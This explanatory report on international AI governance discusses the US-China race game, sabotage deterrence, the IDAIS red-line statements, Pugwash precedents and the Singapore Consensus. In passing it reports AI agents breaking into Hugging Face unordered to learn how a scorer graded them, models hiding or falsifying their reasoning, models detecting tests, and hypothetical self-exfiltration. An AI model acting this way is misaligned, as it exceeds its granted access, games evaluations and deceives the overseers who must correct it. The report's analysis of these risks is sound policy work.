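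Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods.

Other governments depended on what Washington chose to share. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels, and its chief technology officer told reporters that questions about who made it were "for NSA" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). An EU spokesman said publicly that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment (Times of Suriname, *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats*). But *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Zerkalo.az, 2026), a Russian-language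 summary of a Politico article, reports that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to keep receiving the most important information late.

There are good reasons to withhold the details. Publishing an attack would help criminals and spies before banks and governments had replaced the vulnerable systems. Other countries can protect themselves without knowing the flaw, because the replacement standards are public. No such remedy exists for a model that escapes its developer's control, so a warning without details would be much less useful in that case.

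Secrecy still reduces trust. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a foreign government may suspect it of exploiting the weaknesses in the meantime, whether or not it does. Code-breaking ability also makes winning the race look more valuable. If racing alone were worth 15 instead of 10 in the two-state game, racing would be the dominant strategy at any risk below about 16%, double the earlier figure.

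States also cannot reassure each other by restraining AI development in secret. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and that it was helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)). If the United States is holding some models back, its public position gives China no reason to do the same.

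### Companies, elections and forums

Private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, whereas in Cold War missile negotiations the governments owned the missiles and employed many of the people who understood them. VandeHei calls the NSA the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, and most other governments have no equivalent. A diplomat negotiating a limit may not know what the country's own developers have already built, and those developers have commercial reasons to influence what the diplomat is told.

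Changes of government make promises less credible. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States also joined the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 and left it in 2018, under a new president. A treaty would be politically harder to abandon, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China's leadership changes less often, though outsiders have few ways to predict when its policy will change.

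International forums on AI overlap, and the most detailed texts tend to come from groups that exclude China. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The AI summits and the United Nations include China, but texts that need such broad agreement are usually vaguer. A government can also favour the forum with the weakest requirements, and a small country may have too few specialists to attend them all.

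Poorer states may not favour restraint, even though those with no frontier developer would suffer in a global catastrophe and gain little from anyone's dominance. Many worry more about being left without AI than about its most extreme dangers, and a licensing system designed by rich states can look like a way to keep others out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar complaint by promising access to civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might have to offer computing power or access to models, which would conflict with American efforts to control who gets advanced chips.

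### No plan for a joint response

Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing incidents and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. The organisations would then be discussing a joint response for the first time during the crisis. The warnings about cryptography were muddled even though the US government had months to prepare and the European governments it left short of information were mostly its allies, which suggests that a joint response to an AI incident could be muddled too.

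Other fields have arrangements in place before an emergency occurs. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify, and Mengesha warns that states may have less time to learn from early failures.

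He proposes a registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file what they would do in each one, at what point and with what resources. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

Governments would probably refuse to file their most sensitive plans with a foreign body, and both governments and companies gain bargaining power by keeping their intentions vague. A more modest version could work between states, in which they agree on a list of incidents that require a call and each names an official to take it. Neither state would have to slow down, so this avoids the hardest part of the two-state game.

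### Keeping a national lead

Some policymakers would rather win the race than negotiate an end to it. A state with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to improve safety without falling behind, which a state level with its rival cannot do. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead when capabilities are public. A lead also gives a state more to bargain with.

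Relying on a national lead in AI works only if someone uses the extra time to work on safety. The United States may be well ahead of China, but OpenAI is not well ahead of Anthropic, so a government using this strategy would still have to restrain competition between its own companies.

A lead can also disappear through theft. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If a rival can copy the best model's weights, the leader pays for the research but keeps little of the advantage. Better security would help and be worthwhile under almost any strategy.

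### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race for advanced AI may try to sabotage its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

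Deterrence can work even if sabotage usually fails. When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, racing alone is worth 7.5 in the two-state game and mutual restraint is worth 6. If the rival can wreck the project with probability d before it does any harm, leaving the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth 7.5(1 − d). This is less than 6 once d exceeds 20%. The threat of sabotage would then remove the incentive to race alone, which promises would not do at this level of risk.

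The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on timing, because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. From outside, a training run for a dangerous system looks much like any other, and better methods may not be visible at all. So a government might strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war between nuclear powers. Destroying a data centre achieves little if copies of the finished model are already stored elsewhere.

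Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. Inspections would also help by showing a nervous government that its rival's project was harmless, so even states that rely on deterrence have a reason to negotiate inspections.

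## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what have they agreed?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which scientists, mainly from China and the West, write joint proposals for preventing AI catastrophes. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A few officials have taken part, but these are essentially unofficial, or "Track 2", talks, so signing a statement does not commit any government to it.

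FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series. The forum started as a FAR.AI project and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS says that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which the scientists want to regulate.

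| Meeting | Dates | Partners of the organisers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation, Russell's centre | Registration, audits and shutdown |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, safety assurance, verification research |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
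| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological misuse |

### How a statement reaches officials

In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations, and wrote a statement based on the discussion. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. They did much the same in Shanghai. In Venice they presented to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Oxford group published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the first government summit on AI safety opened in Britain.

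The scientists finish the text before officials see it, which prevents ministries from weakening it but also means that none has agreed to its contents. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", which does not commit them to anything.

The "consensus" in a statement covers only what its signatories could accept, and attendees who disagree can leave their names off. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Oxford meeting, but only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute.

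### Oxford: registration and shutdown

The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They said registration would give governments "critical and currently missing visibility" into emerging risks (IDAIS, 2023). They also warned that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and that even AI that does what its designers intend could destabilise institutions.

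Their most drastic proposal was to define red lines and shut down any system that crosses one, including all its copies. A developer could do this with a model that runs only on servers it controls, but not with an open-weight model, because nobody knows where all the copies are. The signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies, but criminals would be unlikely to register theirs. Applied consistently, the proposal would rule out publishing the weights of any model that might later cross a red line.

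The scientists also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. Deciding what counts as safety spending is difficult. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling work it already does. The scientists repeated the request in Beijing without settling what counts.

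### The five Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the red lines that the Oxford signatories had left undefined. Its signatories said the list was not exhaustive and planned to add to it at later meetings.

| Red line | What an AI system must not do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability |
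| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; it also must not "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" |
| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | be capable of acting to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of crossing any of the other lines |

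The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack crosses the line even if it never attempts one. The red line on power seeking concerns what a system does, so a test before release can only suggest whether a model will cross it.

Developers and regulators can now compare all five with what happened in 2026.

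The red line on cyberattacks appears to have been crossed. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that no human had ordered. Lawyers could dispute whether the losses were serious, but the red line concerns what AI systems are able to do, and agents that can break into one company's systems uninvited could plausibly do serious damage at another. The red line also has a large gap, because it covers only attacks that an AI carries out autonomously, not those in which a criminal directs a model step by step.

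Developers have probably not crossed the line on self-improvement, at least as far as is publicly known. They use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, but people approve the projects and supply the chips. The wording requires approval but does not specify how often. A developer could stay within the line even if a manager approved a year of automated research at once and the work then became too fast for anyone to follow. It might be better to require approval for each training run, since someone would at least have to look at the results of the previous one.

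The London statement contains the best evidence on weapons in the dialogues' own texts. Its signatories wrote that within two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. They also wrote that controlled studies had found AI gave substantial help with virology protocols, compared with using the internet alone. This evidence is close to the line but does not show that a model has crossed it, because a protocol for handling a virus is not a design for a weapon. The reference to the weapons conventions is odd because those treaties bind states, so a government using an AI system can violate one but the system itself cannot.

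Whether any system has crossed the power-seeking line depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems gained access nobody had given them, mostly to find out how a scorer would grade them. They arguably crossed the line, because it has no exception for harmless motives.

The deception line is the hardest to check. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. The employees knew about this, so the deception had not worked consistently. Inspectors can catch a model that deceives people some of the time, but if a model did so consistently, both they and its designers would believe that it had not crossed the line.

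### Enforcing the lines

The Beijing signatories wanted each country to register models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability. National regulators would adopt globally aligned rules, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line, using rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the global standard, and companies from countries that failed would lose access to foreign markets.

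The threat of losing markets would work well on a country whose developers depend on exports. It would work less well between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer their services in mainland China. It also would not apply to models that developers keep for their own use, or to models whose weights people abroad can download for free.

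### Venice: a warning before the line

A test can show that a model has crossed a red line only after the dangerous model exists. Six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists designed a system meant to give earlier warning, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) divides into three parts.

Each state would first give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. An international body would then bring these authorities together to agree on minimum precautions: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires, which are signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. The authorities would also write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents. Mengesha later proposed a similar registry of planned responses, but the scientists in Venice assigned the task to states.

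The safety assurance framework applies to developers and relies mainly on an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold need only limited testing. If a model exceeds it, the developer must submit a safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community and give independent auditors access to its staff, systems and records. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

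The threshold must be far enough below the red line that a model can't cross the line before testing and review are complete. Suppose the red line is a 50% success rate at breaking into test networks, and a model in training gains 5 percentage points a month. If the developer tests every three months, the model can gain 15 points between tests. If training continues while experts take two months to review the safety case, it gains another 10, so the threshold can be no higher than 25%. If training stops during the review, the threshold can be 35%, and fewer models would trigger a review.

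In the earlier example, Northlight had to repair Heron's safeguards before release but could keep training the model in the meantime. Under the strictest version of the Venice framework, the company would have had to halt training until the experts gave their approval.

The developer's duties continue after deployment. Automatic checks would monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut the model down safely if someone used it in conditions the case did not cover. For example, if Northlight had argued that Heron was safe because only vetted customers could use its security functions, the checks would have to detect when an unvetted customer gained access.

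The third part is research into verification. The signatories proposed that many governments and philanthropists pay into international funds to develop ways of checking a developer's safety claims without exposing its secrets. States might later use the same methods to check each other's claims. The signatories wanted these funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development but, unlike in Oxford and Beijing, they did not name a figure.

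All this depends on states agreeing to cooperate on safety while they compete over capability. Rivals can share a method for reporting incidents without revealing much, but they will be far more reluctant to share the results of a cyber evaluation, because a model that scores higher is also more useful to an intelligence agency.

### Shanghai: deception and verifiable lines

Ten months later in Shanghai, the scientists discussed AI that deceives people and escapes their control. Their earlier statements had treated these mainly as future risks, but now they wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control, and they included examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on China's AI policy, describes this as a sign of greater urgency, though it also notes that much of the Shanghai statement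 repeats earlier ones. Concordia's chief executive signed the statement.

As in Venice, the scientists called for evaluations and monitoring by developers. They added a call for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards to a finished model. They also called for global red lines on AI's behaviour that states can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.

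"Verifiable" is an important addition because the Beijing lines depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same model had crossed them. A verifiable line would need a fixed test and a numerical threshold. Days after the meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its hosts, released a risk framework written with Concordia AI that is a step towards this. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, and a companion report describes tests of 18 leading models against them.

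Violations of red lines on behaviour would, however, be easier to prove than compliance. An inspector can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but showing that a model will never disable its monitoring would require ruling out every situation in which it might. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### London: hackers and pathogens

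In London the scientists shifted their focus from AI systems acting against people to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in English and Chinese. The scientists' main forecast was that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

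Recent events had made cyberattacks hard to ignore. Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic announced it was restricting access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The scientists at the meeting wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

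The subject may also have been easier to agree on. Whatever they think about racing each other, the United States and China both benefit if criminal gangs cannot shut down their hospitals. The statement gives the two countries a particular responsibility for coordination, but it contains no request that either limit its own hacking.

The scientists wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds for cyberattacks together. A model above a threshold would be tested before deployment, and the developer would delay its wider release where necessary. Trusted defenders would get the model early. The scientists considered delay especially important for open-weight models.

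They wanted to put these thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", probably because voluntary restraint binds only the company that practises it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview, but it could not stop a competitor from publishing a similar model. The compact would not require a treaty between states. The parties named are governments and developers, so a set of national contracts or statutes would be enough. Six weeks later, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a similar process of early access for trusted partners but left every step optional for developers.

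The biological proposals deal more directly with open-weight models. Developers would remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, because users can strip out safeguards added later. The scientists acknowledged that this would slow but not permanently stop its spread. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that someone who designed a pathogen with AI would still struggle to obtain the material to make it. This seems one of the most useful ideas in the statement, because it works whichever model the person used.

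The English and Chinese versions do not match exactly. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. The definitions of non-state actors also differ. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on contract for a spy agency would count only under the English definition. The mismatch does little harm in a scientists' statement, but treaty negotiators would have to resolve it.

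The London text mentions loss of control only as one of the future risks. Three months later, the Hugging Face attack resulted from an evaluation of cyberattack capabilities. The London signatories wanted more tests of this kind, but their list of priorities did not include a standard for containing the models being tested.

### Who signed, and who did not

Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The number of signatories grew at first. IDAIS lists 20 for the Oxford statement, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice, including the organisers' staff.

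None of the Oxford signatories worked for a leading AI company. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory from a leading American developer. The Shanghai signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI. All of them signed as individuals, and their employers took on no obligations.

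No employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements. Neither did Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but dismisses fears of human extinction. The dialogues bring together people who already take extreme risks seriously. Their agreement shows that people in different countries share the concern, but it gives little indication of how common the concern is among AI scientists in general. Almost none of the signatories are from institutions in poorer countries other than China.

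The Chinese signatories are closer to their government than most of the Western ones. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight bodies that make up China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Three of them, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have co-hosted dialogues, and people from three more had signed a statement by the end of the Venice meeting. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed in Beijing and Venice, and a senior official from the country's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. No serving US government official signed any of the first four statements.

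## Do talks among scientists and former officials change what governments do?

The scientists at these dialogues cannot set policy, so their talks affect it only if officials take up their ideas. Supporters often cite the Cold War as proof that officials will. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety to the Pugwash conferences in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Scientists from East and West have discussed nuclear weapons at Pugwash since 1957, and Gardels credits the conferences with influence on the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the limits on missile defences, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Historians are more cautious about how much influence Pugwash had.

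### How talk could reach policy

Unofficial talks could give two governments a shared understanding of a danger, which would help each trust the other to hold back. If American and Chinese scientists study the same test results and reach the same conclusion, each group can vouch for it to its own officials, who might dismiss the same claim from the other side's diplomats.

Participants can also try out proposals that officials cannot yet raise. If a negotiator suggests a concession, the other side may treat it as an offer, but a government can disown a professor's suggestion if it goes badly. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran its central office, called Pugwash a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially" (quoted in Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018).

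Private meetings can maintain contact when official talks stop. Pugwash's organising committee first met in December 1957, just after disarmament talks at the United Nations had broken down. Unofficial talks can also supply draft text. Diplomats preparing for a summit have little time, and a paragraph that experts from both countries have already argued over saves them work.

Talks like these change policy only if several conditions are all met. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests separately whether the talks changed participants' minds, whether participants would not have changed their minds without the talks, and whether they then changed their government's policy. If each of these three conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, all three would be met only about a third of the time.

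### Pugwash and the test ban

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first conference, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Five years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree about underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies.

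At the London conference of 3–7 September 1962, scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could stand on Soviet soil without foreign staff. Three weeks later, the Soviet leader Khrushchev (1962) mentioned the conference in a letter to President Kennedy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. He said he still thought such stations unnecessary, but offered to accept two or three on the territory of each nuclear power. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed that the suggestion deserved "intensive development", but wanted many more stations and some on-site inspections.

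The idea soon became part of official bargaining. In December a British minister told Parliament that the stations could help but could not replace inspections (Hansard, 1962). By January Khrushchev had agreed to move two of the proposed stations at the president's request, according to an editor's note to a published letter from Kennedy. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a head of government mentioned the unofficial meeting in the same letter in which he changed his offer.

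Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Khrushchev credited two Britons, Edward Bullard and William Penney, but a November 1962 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past credited three Americans and three Soviets. Penney had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, so if the idea was partly his, it did not come entirely from outside government.

The stations did not settle the dispute, however. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the Soviets would accept two or three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and might have settled for five or six. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a fear that better seismometers could not remove. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but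 not underground, where the only tests the stations were meant to detect took place.

Burr and Montford attribute the breakthrough to secret messages between the leaders and to a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. The United States had first suggested a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959. Adamskii, a physicist at the Soviet weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, has described how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, also lobbied policymakers for such a ban. There is therefore a strong case that Pugwash changed what the leaders negotiated about in the winter of 1962–63, but a much weaker case that it produced the treaty.

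Khrushchev's letters and remarks also show how leaders use experts. In September 1962 he argued that governments could move quickly because the scientists already agreed. After the talks on inspections failed, he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspections were "only scientists employed by US and British government".

### Pugwash and missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many American scientists thought these defences would make war more likely. A rival could overwhelm them by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. The defences would also give an advantage to whoever struck first in a crisis, because the attacker would then have to stop only the enemy's surviving warheads.

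Soviet scientists did not accept this reasoning at first, and the Americans at Pugwash worked hard to persuade them, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings held in between. They took place outside the main conferences, but Pugwash had built the connections that made them possible when the two sides had few other ways to talk about security.

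The evidence that the scientists then persuaded the Kremlin is weaker. Soviet participants had connections to the leadership, including Leonid Brezhnev, but Rani found very little evidence that they appealed to the leaders directly. In a 1972 report, one of the most useful documents from the Soviet archives, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group credited Pugwash proposals with half a dozen treaties, but he wrote the report to justify continued government support.

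Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two defensive sites. They wanted an arms control success, and they may have concluded that missile defence would not work, so they would lose little by giving it up. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as the one in which the scientists' warnings were crucial. On those odds, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is at most a half, and probably lower, because Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials.

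Historians still take the Pugwash conferences seriously. According to Kraft and colleagues, the conferences arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy summarised a literature review and reported that people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the missile treaty credited the conferences. Their testimony is some evidence of influence, although retired negotiators have nothing to lose by being generous with credit.

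Pugwash is also the most famous success of its kind, so it is a poor guide to the average dialogue, as a reader of Rani's study pointed out. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much the best dialogues can achieve, since a few large successes may account for most of the benefit. Pugwash also cost little. Its American branch estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, and in most years it made do with about half that. Even a small chance of helping to limit a type of nuclear weapon is worth far more, so such talks are worth funding even if they are unlikely to succeed, though their low chance of success is a good reason not to rely on them.

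### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. Its participants include scholars, former officials and military experts, whereas most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety are scientists. The Brookings and Tsinghua participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because two armed forces may use a word like "autonomous" for quite different weapons.

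In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement fell within the scope of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which had by then been running for five years, but the timing alone does not show that the dialogue influenced it. Washington had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the idea did not need to come from the dialogue. Beijing's agreement is harder to explain. Former officials with good contacts could have helped, but no known equivalent of Khrushchev's letter shows that they did.

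Other AI cases have the same weakness. The table compares them with the two from the Cold War.

| Unofficial talks | Later official act or pledge | What connects them | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash in London, September 1962 | Leaders bargain over unmanned seismic stations | Khrushchev named the conference in his offer | Few, for the bargaining itself |
| Pugwash and related meetings, 1960s | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Testimony that a leading Soviet scientist changed his mind, and scientists' access to leaders | Doubts about the technology, and the wish for an agreement |
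| Brookings-Tsinghua, from 2019 | US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Sequence and subject only | Existing American policy |
| Scientists' red lines, Beijing, March 2024 | Companies promise to set risk thresholds at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | Sequence and subject only | Anthropic and OpenAI had published such thresholds in 2023 |
| Scientists' call for incident reporting between states, Venice, September 2024 | US-China channel for AI incidents, announced September 2026 | Sequence and subject only | The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 |

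The gap may partly reflect the age of the evidence. The two leaders' letters of 1962 were secret at the time, and any similar papers from 2024 would still be secret now. By 2060, historians may be able to fill in some of the third column. For now, any claim that these dialogues produced the official acts, or that they had no effect, is a guess.

### Singapore: agreeing on what to study

Singapore's government has convened two meetings on research priorities, one in April 2025 and one on 18–19 May 2026, each called an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Government officials take part, so the meetings are, strictly speaking, Track 1.5 talks. Each led to a document called the Singapore Consensus.

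*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds societal resilience to the three research areas in the 2025 version: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It does so because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. The new area includes faster patching of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Other new priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect them, and ways to check AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems.

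A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility", which means people can stop it while it is running.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, who founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, sat on the steering committee. Officials from Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU also took part, but the list of contributors includes no US government employee.

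Company staff probably found this text easier to support than a list of red lines because it imposes nothing on their employers. Casper and Mindermann call it "not a policy document" and argue that competitors give up little or nothing by sharing research priorities. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Agreeing on what to study does not provide those incentives. The document came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One contributor to the document worked at OpenAI, but contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

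The consensus can still help if it changes what people fund. Governments and foundations could cite it when they call for research proposals, and standards bodies could turn the principles for agents into requirements that customers can write into contracts. Citations and contracts would leave a record, so the influence of the Singapore documents should be easier to trace than that of private talks between former generals.

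### A deadline at the end of 2026

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed, and the Chinese developer Z.ai joined as an organisation.

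The call has broad support partly because the campaign does not endorse any particular red lines. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but a former president and a computer scientist can both sign without agreeing on what to prohibit. In Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety instead set out five specific red lines, with 25 signatories.

The organisers' timetable was also more modest than their demand. They hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in July would define a clear set. By the end of the year, the General Assembly might pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might open treaty talks. Either outcome would start negotiations, whereas the organisers called for an agreement that governments can already enforce. By early December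 governments had not reached such an agreement.

The organisers report holding six workshops in five countries and having contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. The same six dangers, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and mass manipulation, came up at every workshop, and the organisers see this as potential convergence. But they chose whom to invite, and it is much easier to agree that a danger exists than to agree on a threshold and a penalty.

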